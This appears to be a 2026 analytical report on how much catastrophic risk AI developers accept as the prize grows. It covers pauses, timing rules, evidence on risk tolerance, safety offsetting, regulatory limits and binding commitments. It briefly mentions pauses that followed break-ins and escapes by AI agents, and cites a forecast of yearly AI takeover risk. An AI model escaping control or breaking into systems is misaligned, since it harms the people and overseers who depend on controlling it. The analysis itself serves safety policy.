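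According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says the September pause also hurt its competitive position. Any such harm is hard to see from outside. The company began releasing Astra within weeks of the August pause, and in November the research group Epoch AI found that the latest versions of Astra and Anthropic's Claude roughly tied on its capabilities index.

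OpenAI may have lost little ground because its closest rival, Anthropic, slowed down too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic argued its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A developer that stops while its rivals continue could lose much more ground.

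### How long a lead developers have

If the AI Futures Project is right that a rival would need about a year to catch up, the two leading developers could wait together for a while without being overtaken. Epoch AI's comparison of their released models suggests that the gap between the two is much smaller. Both have stronger unreleased models, so one may be further ahead than it appears.

In November and December, OpenAI and Anthropic published some internal data that might help show which company is ahead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, showed how well successive OpenAI models predict text before reinforcement learning, although he knew this would give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's curve. But we can't tell who leads by comparing the two curves, because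 OpenAI tested its models on its own private code.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the prediction error on OpenAI's curve has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. At the new rate, a developer that stops all progress for 11 days gives up as much improvement on this measure as it used to give up in 11 weeks. A short halt therefore sacrifices more capability than before, but it also keeps more dangerous models away for longer.

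OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity, a measure of prediction error, may gain less time than it seems to. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction error but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Anthropic warns that developers held back by such a limit could rely more on reinforcement learning, or spend the time finding better training methods. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still think a limit would be good, but weaker than other ways of slowing down.

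Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that their best models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot". A seven-month lead is substantial for a company planning a six-week delay, but not for a government considering a two-year one. If American developers spent all seven months on safety, they could cut a 20% risk to about 18% at a λ of 20%, or to 13% at a λ of 50%.

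US chip rules could lengthen the lead. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to this computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

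If all Chinese progress slowed by half, a seven-month lead would grow to 13 months after a year. American developers could instead slow down by half and keep their current lead. But this calculation applies one company's worst case to a whole country. Chinese developers might also find more efficient methods or obtain chips illegally.

The timing rule treats the chance of being beaten as the same in every month, which is unrealistic for a developer with a clear lead. Such a developer faces little risk of losing in the first weeks of a delay, and more as rivals catch up. It therefore has good reason to pause briefly, even if applying the rule to a whole year favors launching.

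### Lives and income lost in a year

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so Amodei knows the harm a delay can do. Heart and circulatory disease and cancer together kill about 30 million people a year. If delaying AI by a year delayed cures for both by a year, and the cures would have reached everyone, the delay would lead to up to 30 million preventable deaths.

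The real number would probably be lower. Tuberculosis has been curable for more than 70 years and still kills over a million people annually, mostly in poor countries. New treatments also need trials, factories and doctors, which a superintelligence could speed up but not skip. Even so, if a cure takes ten years after the launch, delaying the launch by a year also delays the cure by a year. The delay does less harm if researchers can make progress without the superintelligence. If existing AI can do half of the work, for example, a year's delay might hold back the cure by only six months.

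Thirty million deaths from a year's delay would be about 0.4% of the world's population. If the risk of extinction is 20%, a year of safety work therefore has to reduce that risk by only about 2%, to 19.6%, to save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay. If superintelligence would have prevented every death, the reduction has to be about 4%. Even pessimists about alignment could accept that a year's delay would reduce the risk that much, as long as somebody uses the time for safety work.

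A delay also costs income. In Jones's example of AI that raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%, waiting a year leaves consumption 7% lower in every later year than it would have been. With γ = 2, this lowers the average American's well-being by just over 1% at first, and by about 0.1% once people are ten times richer. The loss is worse for poor people.

### What the timing rule gives

These estimates support only a wide range. For λ, 5% a year represents the pessimists and 50% the optimists. The chance of losing the prize for good might be 2% a year if rivals are far behind or slow down too. It might be 50% for a developer that stops alone while others are level with it. (Losing for good is much worse than having the second-best model for a few months.)

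The table compares a developer that gets nothing if a rival succeeds with someone who would still keep 90% of the benefits. It assumes that the rival's system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe.

| Yearly safety progress (λ) | Yearly chance of losing | Cutoff if the winner takes all | Cutoff if the loser keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 91% | 25% |
| 5% | 2% | 29% | 8% |
| 20% | 10% | 33% | 9% |
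| 50% | 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

With a winner-take-all prize, the risk of catastrophe above which a developer should wait ranges from 4% to 91%, depending on the numbers it assumes, so it could defend almost any decision by choosing convenient ones. At a 20% risk, it should wait only if safety progress is fast and its rivals are unlikely to win.

At a 20% risk, someone who would keep most of the benefits should wait in every row except the first, where safety progress is slow and the rival has a 50% chance of winning within a year. A person with no rivals who worries only about people dying before the launch should be even more cautious. Assuming a 1,400-year life, no discounting and today's death rate, that person's cutoff is about 13% if λ is 5%, 3.5% if λ is 20% and 1.4% if λ is 50%.

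Altman has said that giving more attention to safety will have a cost but will be worth it, because it will maintain confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). A company that loses the public's confidence might face strict regulation or a ban, and could lose the prize that way too. If going too fast made that more likely, a company would lose less by waiting than is assumed in the table.

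## Evidence on whether people accept more risk for larger gains

Economists and psychologists have studied how much risk people accept, from the dangers of mining and driving to gambles for a few hundred dollars. None of these studies involves a chance of extinction. In many, the prize and the baseline also change together, so they don't directly show how people respond to a larger prize alone.

### Risks from everyday technologies

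In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between benefit and danger by trial and error, and therefore that the risks people already run show what they are willing to accept. He compared death rates with the money value of the benefits for mining, flying, electricity and other activities. He reported that accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from dangers imposed on them.

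In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed Starr's data and got very different results. Starr had treated a miner's whole wage as payment for danger. When they subtracted the $2 an hour that miners would have earned for the work itself, risk rose only in proportion to the extra pay. For other voluntary activities, the best-fitting curve implied 3.5 times the risk for twice the benefit. For involuntary activities it implied 64 times the risk, but Starr had only four such data points, and he had placed one of them, natural disasters, arbitrarily because they have no benefit. His estimate of electricity's value to each American was also about ten times what Otway and Cohen got by another reasonable method. They concluded that no simple formula relating risk to benefit was likely to hold.

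Starr's assumption also fits AI poorly, because a society can tighten its rules after a plane crash but can't learn by trial and error from its own extinction. People may also live with a risk without having judged it acceptable. For example, Americans drove much more as they grew richer, probably because more of them could afford cars.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate either the benefits or the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The participants then judged how much safer each one should be, or how much riskier it could acceptably become. They accepted more risk from more beneficial activities, but the correlation was only 0.42 among those who had first rated risks and 0.31 among those who had first rated benefits. In both groups, differences in benefit accounted for less than a fifth of the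 differences in acceptable risk.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. This time the correlations were slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the answers are hard to make sense of. Participants rated handguns as the riskiest of the 30 items and below average in benefits, yet they thought the risk from handguns was about right and wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer.

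In two thirds of their answers, participants accepted the present level of risk, so the study's measure of acceptable risk mostly reflects how dangerous people think each activity already is. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence that benefits don't affect how much risk people accept. But the two surveys were small and had opposite results, so they can't establish how much benefits matter.

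Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that surveys up to the early 1980s generally supported Starr's claim that people tolerate more risk from activities they find highly beneficial. But people also cared about whether they could control the danger, how well they understood it, who bore it and whether it could kill many people at once. The more dread a hazard evoked, the more they wanted its risk reduced. An AI catastrophe would have all the features that make people less willing to accept a risk, so the public may demand much more safety from AI than from an ordinary technology with the same benefits.

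Slovic and colleagues also describe a 1983 study in which some participants saw highly beneficial activities as low in risk and activities with few benefits as dangerous. An AI developer who thinks this way might run a greater risk as the prize grows, even if the maximum risk it is willing to accept stays the same. For example, a developer with a 10% limit would go ahead despite a true risk of 20% if excitement about the prize led it to estimate the risk at 8%.

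### Gambles with real money

Experimenters can control the stakes exactly, though they can't afford very large ones. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave 212 students and business-school staff a list of ten choices between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of the higher payoff rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last, so nearly everyone switched to the risky option at some point. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safe option four times and then switch.

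They then multiplied all the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90. At the highest level, the safe option paid $180 or $144 and the risky one paid $346.50 or $9. The third column below shows how likely the low payoff was when people began choosing the risky option, calculated from the average number of safe choices.

| Payoffs | Safe choices, real money | Accepted chance of the low payoff | Safe choices, imaginary money |
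|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | 38% | not tested |
| 20 times larger | 6.0 | 30% | 4.9 |
| 50 times larger | 6.8 | 22% | 5.1 |
| 90 times larger | 7.2 | 18% | 5.3 |

When the stakes were 90 times larger, people accepted only about half as high a chance of the bad outcome. Six of the 18 people who played at this level refused any chance of getting only $9.

The safe payoffs grew by the same multiple as the risky ones, so people had more to lose as well as more to gain, and the result does not mean that a larger prize alone makes people more cautious. In the now-or-never formula, the cutoff would stay the same if well-being rose in proportion to money, or if utility had a constant curvature below 1. But the players became more careful, so the increase in what they could keep evidently mattered more to them than the increase in the prize. If only the $3.85 prize had grown, they would almost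 certainly have gambled more.

Critics pointed out that everyone had played for small sums before playing for large ones, which might have affected their choices. In a 2005 follow-up, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, Holt and Laury had 168 students each play at a single payoff level. Those who played for the original payoffs made 5.7 safe choices on average, and those who played for 20 times as much made 6.7, so the order of play doesn't explain the earlier result. With imaginary money, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7.

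When the money was imaginary, the players underestimated how careful they would be with a few hundred real dollars, which is a reason to distrust what people say about much larger gambles. Someone who tells an interviewer that a 20% risk of extinction is worth taking may also feel differently when the decision is real.

Winning money in the large gamble had almost no effect on how people played afterwards. This is little evidence against the idea that richer people are more careful, because a prize of $77 or even $346.50 barely changes anyone's wealth.

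The experiment also shows that a formula can fail badly outside the range of payoffs tested. Holt and Laury fitted a utility function whose curvature rises with the payoff, from about 0.3 at $3.85 to 1.8 at $346.50, and it matches the choices well. At $40,000, roughly a year's consumption for an American, the same function gives a curvature of about 49. A person with that curvature would refuse almost any gamble over a year's income, and hardly anyone behaves like that.

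### How quickly extra income loses value

In Jones's models, the curvature, γ, largely determines how much more risk a larger economic prize can justify. The next table uses the simple example without growth, in which a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| Curvature (γ) | Cutoff for ten times today's consumption | A thousand times | Limitless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 54% | 100% |
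| 1.2 | 24% | 38% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 24% | 25% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 14% |

Raising the prize from ten times today's consumption to a thousand times nearly doubles the cutoff for acceptable risk at γ = 1, but adds only about one percentage point at γ = 2, because well-being then has a ceiling. Two economists who disagree about whether γ is 1 or 2 could therefore disagree modestly about how much risk to accept for AI that makes people ten times richer, but enormously if it makes them limitlessly rich.

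Economists estimate γ in several ways. *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) uses the hours people work. In the simplest case, a 1% rise in wages lets each hour of work buy 1% more, but it also makes people richer, which lowers the value of each extra dollar by γ%. So when wages rise, people should work more if γ is below 1 and less if it is above 1. In practice, higher wages do not make people cut their hours sharply, so γ can't be very high.

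Chetty calculates an average γ of 0.71 from 33 sets of estimates, with values ranging from 0.15 to 1.78. The average rises to 0.97 with the largest adjustment the evidence permits for people needing to spend more when they work more. For γ to be above 2, wage rises would have to reduce working hours more than any of the 33 studies found.

Estimates of relative risk aversion based on saving and investment are higher. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, combined 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and found that researchers publish large estimates more often than small ones. After correcting for this, they put the average at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. According to the 2022 version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, selective publication had inflated the average roughly sevenfold in both fields.

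An estimate of 1 from these studies does not establish that utility is logarithmic. In Jones's formula, γ describes both how people feel about risk and how willing they are to let their consumption vary over time. Elminejad and colleagues deliberately separated the two, and their figures cover only the first. For the second, they cite an earlier meta-analysis by Havranek that implies a γ of about 3. Neither estimate directly measures how much better life would be for someone a thousand times richer, which is what a planner deciding about AI needs to know.

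Farmers appear even more cautious. *The Yeoman's Portfolio* (2026) infers risk aversion from farmers' crop choices in more than 2,300 American counties. The median county had a γ of 3.9 in 1889 and 4.0 in 1899, but in about one county in nine the estimate was below zero, which would mean that farmers there liked risk. This is hard to believe for so many farmers and suggests that many of the estimates are very imprecise.

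If γ is 4, the cutoff for limitless consumption is about 5%. If γ is 0.71, well-being has no ceiling and the cutoff is 100%. Nearly every position on economic gains from AI is therefore compatible with some estimate of γ. Values between 1 and 2 have reasonable support, but the cutoff still falls from 100% to 14% across that range.

The estimates also come from people with ordinary incomes. Equitable Growth (2025), an American research organisation, notes that academics know little about the value of extra income below about $14,000 or above about $140,000 a year. The range between those figures is only a tenfold difference in income, and the cutoff depends much less on γ for a tenfold gain than for a limitless one. Studies of ordinary households can't show whether extra income loses value steadily up to $140,000 and then almost stops mattering, or goes on mattering for people a thousand times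 richer.

People may even respond differently to moderate and large changes within that range. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* considers people who can't easily change some of their spending. A family that loses a tenth of its income can't sell a tenth of its house, so it may have to cut back sharply on food and clothes. After a much larger loss, it would move. People therefore dislike moderate swings in income more than their attitude to large swings would suggest, so estimates of γ from moderate risks may be too high for a change as large as the one AI could bring.

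Hammitt (2026) concludes that every method of estimating the value of extra income requires strong assumptions, and that policymakers who use these estimates must rely on judgment. The need for assumptions and judgment is even greater when estimating the value of incomes that nobody has ever had.

### What people pay for safety as they grow richer

Economists can also test the wealth argument by measuring how the value of life changes with income. They usually estimate this value from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If workers need $1,000 a year to accept an added 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they value a life at $10 million.

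Suppose a year of life is worth six years' consumption. An AI that permanently raised consumption by 1% would then justify a risk of death of about 0.17%. If people became twice as rich, the same percentage gain would justify the same risk if the value of life also doubled, but only half that risk if the value of life quadrupled. Richer people should therefore accept less risk for the same percentage gain if the value of life rises faster than income.

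In Jones's model, when consumption rises by 1%, the value of a year of life rises by γ + 1/v percent, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If v is 6, the rise is about 1.2% when γ is 1 and 2.2% when γ is 2, so we can estimate γ from the observed rise in the value of a year of life.

Costa and Kahn (2004), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980*, studied the extra pay for dangerous work in the United States. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2000), in *Survival Is a Luxury Good*, did the same for Taiwan between 1982 and 1997, when incomes were growing fast. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, compared estimates from many countries.

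| Evidence | Increase in the value of life when income rises by 1% | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| United States over time (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5–1.7% | 1.3–1.5 |
| Taiwan over time (Hammitt, Liu and Liu) | 2–3% | 1.8–2.8 |
| Within the United States (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.5–0.7% | 0.3–0.5 |
| Other countries (Viscusi and Masterman) | slightly above 1% | about 0.9 |

As the United States and Taiwan grew richer, their workers wanted more extra pay to take the same risk, much as Jones's argument predicts. Comparisons between people and between countries support the argument much less. Among people in the United States, the value of life rises more slowly than income, which would mean richer people should accept more risk for the same percentage gain.

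The studies over time are closer to the AI case, since growth from AI would make whole societies richer. However, laws, unions and attitudes to danger also changed during those decades, and these changes may have caused some of the increase. A richer society would probably be more careful, but the evidence does not show that its acceptable risk would halve each time its income doubled, which is what the calculations with γ = 2 suggest.

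All these estimates come from small risks to individuals. A worker who accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000 has not agreed to a 1-in-10 chance for any sum. Jones's formula accounts for extra money being worth less to people as they get richer, but it assumes that a risk 1,000 times larger is 1,000 times as bad.

### AI companies as the stakes grew

Since 2023, investors and governments have come to expect far more from AI. In the same period, developers have published limits on the risks they will take, and have sometimes changed those limits.

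| Year | Signs of higher stakes | Stated limits and slowdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches about $2 billion, and investors value Anthropic at around $4 billion | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their first safety frameworks |
| 2024 | A US commission recommends a Manhattan Project for AGI | Sixteen companies promise in Seoul not to exceed risk thresholds they will set themselves |
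| 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue passes $20 billion, and a share sale values it at $500 billion | OpenAI's revised framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| 2026 | Investors value Anthropic at $380 billion in February, and the US and Chinese presidents discuss AI in September | Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause in February, but from the summer both companies pause some of their work, and OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence |

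Up to early 2026, developers seem to have accepted more risk as the prize grew. Anthropic dropped its promise within two weeks of announcing its $380 billion valuation. But both companies later slowed down voluntarily, when nobody had reason to think the prize had shrunk.

Competition changed at the same time as the prize, and it can have the same effect on acceptable risk. Suppose the highest risk a developer will accept rises from 50% to 67%. In a now-or-never choice with a baseline value of 50, raising the value of success from 100 to 150 would cause this. In a winner-take-all race where safety work removes 10% of the danger each year, the same rise would occur if the yearly chance of being beaten went from 10% to 20%, even if the prize stayed the same. An outsider who saw only the developer's behaviour couldn't tell whether the prize or the competition had changed.

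Developers also learned more about the danger. A company with a fixed cutoff of 10% would stop if it raised its estimate of the risk from 5% to 15%. The pauses of 2026 followed break-ins and escapes by AI agents, so they could easily have happened without any change in how much risk the companies would accept. Promises could easily have been loosened without such a change too, since Anthropic's main reasons for rewriting its policy do not depend on the size of the prize.

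Cause and effect could also run the other way. A company that drops a restriction can release products sooner, which makes it more valuable to investors. The leading companies also copy each other's policies, so similar framework changes at three or four of them may amount to little more than one decision.

A company's valuation is a poor measure of its prize because it includes the company's existing business. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, more than 40 times its annualised revenue, and at $380 billion in February 2026, about 27 times its annualised revenue of $14 billion. Its revenue therefore grew faster than its valuation. If Anthropic could keep its existing business without building anything more dangerous, the now-or-never formula implies that its acceptable risk should have fallen over those 11 months. But if a rival's success would destroy that business,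 having it gives Anthropic no such reason for caution.

None of these companies has published a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, so there is no series of cutoffs to compare with the prize. Written frameworks mostly cover tests and safeguards, and a company could loosen its framework while becoming more careful in practice, or leave it unchanged while taking greater risks. To isolate the effect of the prize, researchers would need to compare similar decisions that developers made with different amounts to gain but the same danger and competition. They could at least do this in a laboratory, by varying the prize in a race like the one Fernández Domingos and Han designed and paying the winners real money.

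## What a moving limit means for treating risk tolerance as fixed

The assumption that developers turn every gain in safety into speed can correctly predict their response to safety work but mispredict their response to a larger prize. A small model shows why.

### A model of speed and risk

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is the danger of the technology, d, times the speed at which the developer works, x. A catastrophe costs the developer L. Speed brings benefits of

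V × x^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

or V × ln x if θ (theta) is 1. V stands for the size of the prize, and θ says how quickly extra speed loses value. When speed doubles, the value of going slightly faster still falls to 71% of what it was if θ is 0.5, to a half if θ is 1, and to a quarter if θ is 2.

A little more speed is worth V / x^θ and adds d × L to the expected loss. The developer speeds up until these are equal, at a speed of (V / (d × L))^(1/θ). Multiplying by d gives the risk it accepts:

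risk = (V/L)^(1/θ) × d^(1 − 1/θ)

With θ = 1, the risk the developer runs is V/L, whatever the danger. If V/L is 10% and a discovery halves the danger, the developer goes twice as fast and still runs a 10% risk. Doubling the prize V would double the risk to 20%, but an outsider who saw only the response to the discovery would say that the developer's tolerance is fixed.

With θ = 2 and V/L = 0.01, the risk is 10% when the danger, d, is 1. Halving d makes the developer speed up by 41%, so the risk falls to 7.1% rather than the 5% it would reach at the original speed. If the prize then doubles, the risk returns to 10%. With θ = 0.5, halving d makes the developer go four times as fast, so the risk doubles.

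Here are the results for developers that all start at a 10% risk:

| θ | Danger halves | Prize doubles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 14% | 10% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12% | 7.1% |

A 1% fall in danger raises speed by about 1/θ percent, and a 1% rise in the prize raises risk by about the same percentage. So anyone who thinks developers choose their own risk and spend all safety gains on speed should also expect a doubled prize to double the risk, as long as L stays the same.

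Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* explains offsetting as ordinary demand. When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but they spend more in total only if demand is very responsive to price. In the model, danger corresponds to the price of speed, and risk corresponds to total spending. Safety work therefore increases risk only if demand for speed is very responsive to danger, which means θ is below 1.

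A safety improvement probably raises total risk only in rare cases. In the model behind *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance*, this happens only under restrictive assumptions, which the announcement describes as highly unlikely to hold in practice. It seems more plausible that companies offset only part of the improvement. In Gan's model of three racing companies, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Speeding up also cancels roughly 30% of the gain from larger improvements.

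Gan's companies also speed up if safety research becomes 25% less productive, because waiting then adds too little safety to justify falling behind. The risk rises to 89%. A developer with a fixed risk tolerance would slow down instead.

### When a catastrophe destroys the prize too

The model so far treats the loss from a catastrophe, L, as constant, but a developer that causes a catastrophe also loses the prize it hoped to win. L therefore grows with the value of the prize, V, so increasing V has less and less effect on how much risk the developer will accept.

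Suppose θ is 0.5 and the developer keeps what it already has, and gains the benefits of speed, only if it avoids catastrophe.

| Prize (V), as a multiple of what the developer already has | Risk at the original danger | Risk after the danger halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 19% | 22% |
| 10 | 31% | 32% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% |

When the prize is small, making it ten times larger raises the risk about twentyfold. Once the prize is far larger than everything else the developer has, the risk settles at one third, and neither a larger prize nor safer technology changes it much. The tolerance is fixed at that point, though at a terribly high level. Trammell's simplest model, in which a laboratory thinks life without AI is no better than catastrophe, gives a similar result.

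The one-third figure is specific to θ = 0.5. With θ = 2, the risk also levels off as the prize grows, but safety work keeps reducing it. In either case, a start-up with only its hopes for AI may already be on the flat part of the curve, while a company with a large, secure existing business could still become more reckless.

### Drivers never had a fixed tolerance either

The idea of offsetting comes from research on road safety. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) trace it to a 1970 paper by Lave and Weber, followed by a rigorous study by the economist Sam Peltzman in 1975. In the 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features in cars. Peltzman found that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists were killed, so total deaths stayed about the same. He attributed this to drivers feeling safer and driving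 more aggressively.

It now looks doubtful that riskier driving fully offsets the benefits of car safety rules. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* notes that several researchers found large reductions in deaths among car occupants, and *Give PrEP a chance* says later work proved Peltzman's results wrong. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still defends the basic theory and says the debate is about how large the response is in each case.

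His theory is more useful here than his estimate. As the critical analysis describes it, drivers have a "demand for risk" that depends on their desire to earn more, since driving faster leaves more time for work, and on the loss they expect from a crash. These two factors are the model's V and L, so a driver whose time became more valuable would accept more risk even if the car stayed the same.

The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde thought a population's target level of risk could change, though he is better known for the idea of a fixed target. Wilde (1982) argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on this target. According to *Risk homeostasis theory*, by Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, the target depends on the benefits and drawbacks of cautious and dangerous behaviour, and moves if any of these changes.

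Wilde (1994), in *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, offered some evidence that risk tolerance is not fixed. In seven countries, road deaths per head varied with the state of the economy. Wilde attributed this to people accepting more risk when driving brought them greater economic benefits. Another explanation is that people drive further in a boom, so more would die even if everyone accepted the same risk per mile.

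Racing drivers are a closer match for AI developers because they also compete for a prize by going fast. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. In NASCAR, however, Econlib cites a 2010 study in which compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, even though crashes became more common. Changes in driver behavior offset the whole safety gain in Formula One but far less of it in NASCAR, and neither result shows how drivers would respond to more prize money.

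### A developer held to an outside limit

If a regulator limits the developer with θ = 2 to a 5% risk, when it would choose 10%, it has to work at half its preferred speed. If the danger then halves, it will double its speed and stay at 5%. Doubling the prize doesn't change the risk, because the developer already wanted to go faster than the rule allows.

An enforced limit therefore makes the usual assumption of a fixed risk tolerance true until the danger has fallen to a quarter of its original level. Up to that point, the developer uses every safety gain to move faster, so safety work still helps people by bringing the benefits sooner at the same risk. After that, the developer would choose a risk below 5% even without the limit, and further safety work lowers the risk again. A regulator that also wants lower risk can tighten the limit as methods improve.

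Limiting speed has the opposite effect. Gan points out that a rule about computing power fixes the dates and lets the risk vary, whereas a ceiling on risk lets the delay vary instead. If the regulator had capped speed, making the technology half as dangerous would have cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%. But if the technology had turned out to be twice as dangerous as expected, the risk would have risen to 10% without anyone breaking the rule.

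Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a limit on risk probably wouldn't work as written. It predicts that companies will run something like a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover each year, a level regulators would find insane if they believed the risk was that high. A company that passed an official test would then probably have passed because somebody had underestimated the risk. In that case the limit would not constrain the developer, and its speed would still depend on its own V/L.

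### Safety methods that reach less careful developers

Developers also differ in how much risk they accept, which matters when a safety technique becomes public. In Binder's 2021 timing model, a planner acting for all humanity would launch at a risk of about 1%, but a government afraid of its own destruction might launch at 9%. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could increase total danger if it brought the risk below the government's cutoff but not below the planner's.

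The warning also requires that a more careful developer would otherwise have launched first. Suppose the government's system carries a 20% risk, which falls by a tenth each year. Without a new safety technique, the government would launch in about seven and a half years, at a risk of 9%. A technique that lets it launch today at 8% would make the outcome slightly safer if no one else would have launched before then. But if a more careful developer would have launched in five years at a risk of 1%, the technique raises the world's risk from 1% to 8%.

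A growing prize makes this more likely if it raises the less careful developer's cutoff. With a 15% cutoff, a much weaker technique would be enough to trigger the launch. Researchers could sometimes avoid the problem by sharing a technique only with developers who accept a strict limit, though such a useful technique would be hard to keep secret.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility of the reverse effect. It argues that without regulation, cautious companies will adopt additional safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones will ignore them and take the lead. This is a reasonable concern about research showing that companies need more tests. It applies much less to research that makes safe development cheaper, which would help cautious companies keep up.

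### How to judge safety research

Safety research is easy to underrate when the prize is growing, because it can help without bringing the risk below its earlier level. With θ = 2, if research halves the danger while the prize doubles, the risk stays at 10%. Without the research, it would have risen to 14%.

Safety research also has to keep up with the prize. To hold the risk steady each time the prize doubles, it has to cut the danger by half if θ is 2, and by three quarters if θ is 1.5. If θ is 1, no amount of it is enough. (Once the prize is so large that its effect levels off, the task gets easier.)

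A developer responds to the danger it perceives, so safety research that only looks effective can be worse than none. Suppose a company with θ = 1 adopts a safeguard that it thinks halves the danger but that does nothing. It doubles its speed and believes it is still running a 10% risk, when the actual risk is 20%. Redwood Research warns that companies under pressure from regulators, staff or the public may choose safeguards that satisfy their critics instead of those that best reduce the risk. Independent checks on whether a safeguard works are therefore especially valuable when developers are inclined to speed up.

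A company already working at top speed can't offset safety work by going faster, and a larger prize doesn't directly speed it up. But the prize attracts investors, who pay for more chips and so raise the top speed.

Faster safety progress can also encourage restraint. The two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can agree to advance no faster than safety research does. In the earlier example, where safety research moved half as fast as AI could, they could sustain this agreement only at a yearly disaster risk above 5%. If safety research moved at four fifths of AI's top speed, they would give up less growth by holding back and could sustain the agreement at any risk above 2%. But they might still race, even if safety progress were very fast.

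### Promising a limit in advance

A developer gives up nothing by promising to keep its risk at or below 10% if it would choose 10% anyway. As the prize grows, however, the developer has more to gain by breaking the promise and going faster. With θ = 2, that gain is equivalent to 1.7% of L after the prize has doubled once, 10% after two doublings, and 33% after three. A penalty that seemed ample when the developer made the promise may therefore be trivial later.

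The case for binding promises about risk depends on expecting a developer's risk tolerance to change. Companies should make these promises early, while they still have little to gain from refusing, and the penalties for breaking them should grow with the prize. For example, a company could agree to forfeit a share of its future profits instead of a fixed sum.

Companies that promised to stay under a risk ceiling would also be promising to wait as long as safety research takes, which nobody knows in advance. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to cut the danger of the final system about 57-fold to meet a ceiling close to 1% a month. This takes at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. A company that has also promised to finish within 30 months can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive,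 the company has to break one promise, and a larger prize makes the ceiling more tempting to break than the deadline.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, companies want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If profits grow while the risk stays the same, that ratio falls, and companies that would once have stopped together may prefer to continue. An agreement reached before then is more useful than a plan to negotiate one when the danger becomes obvious.

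### Shrinking the private prize and the cost of losing

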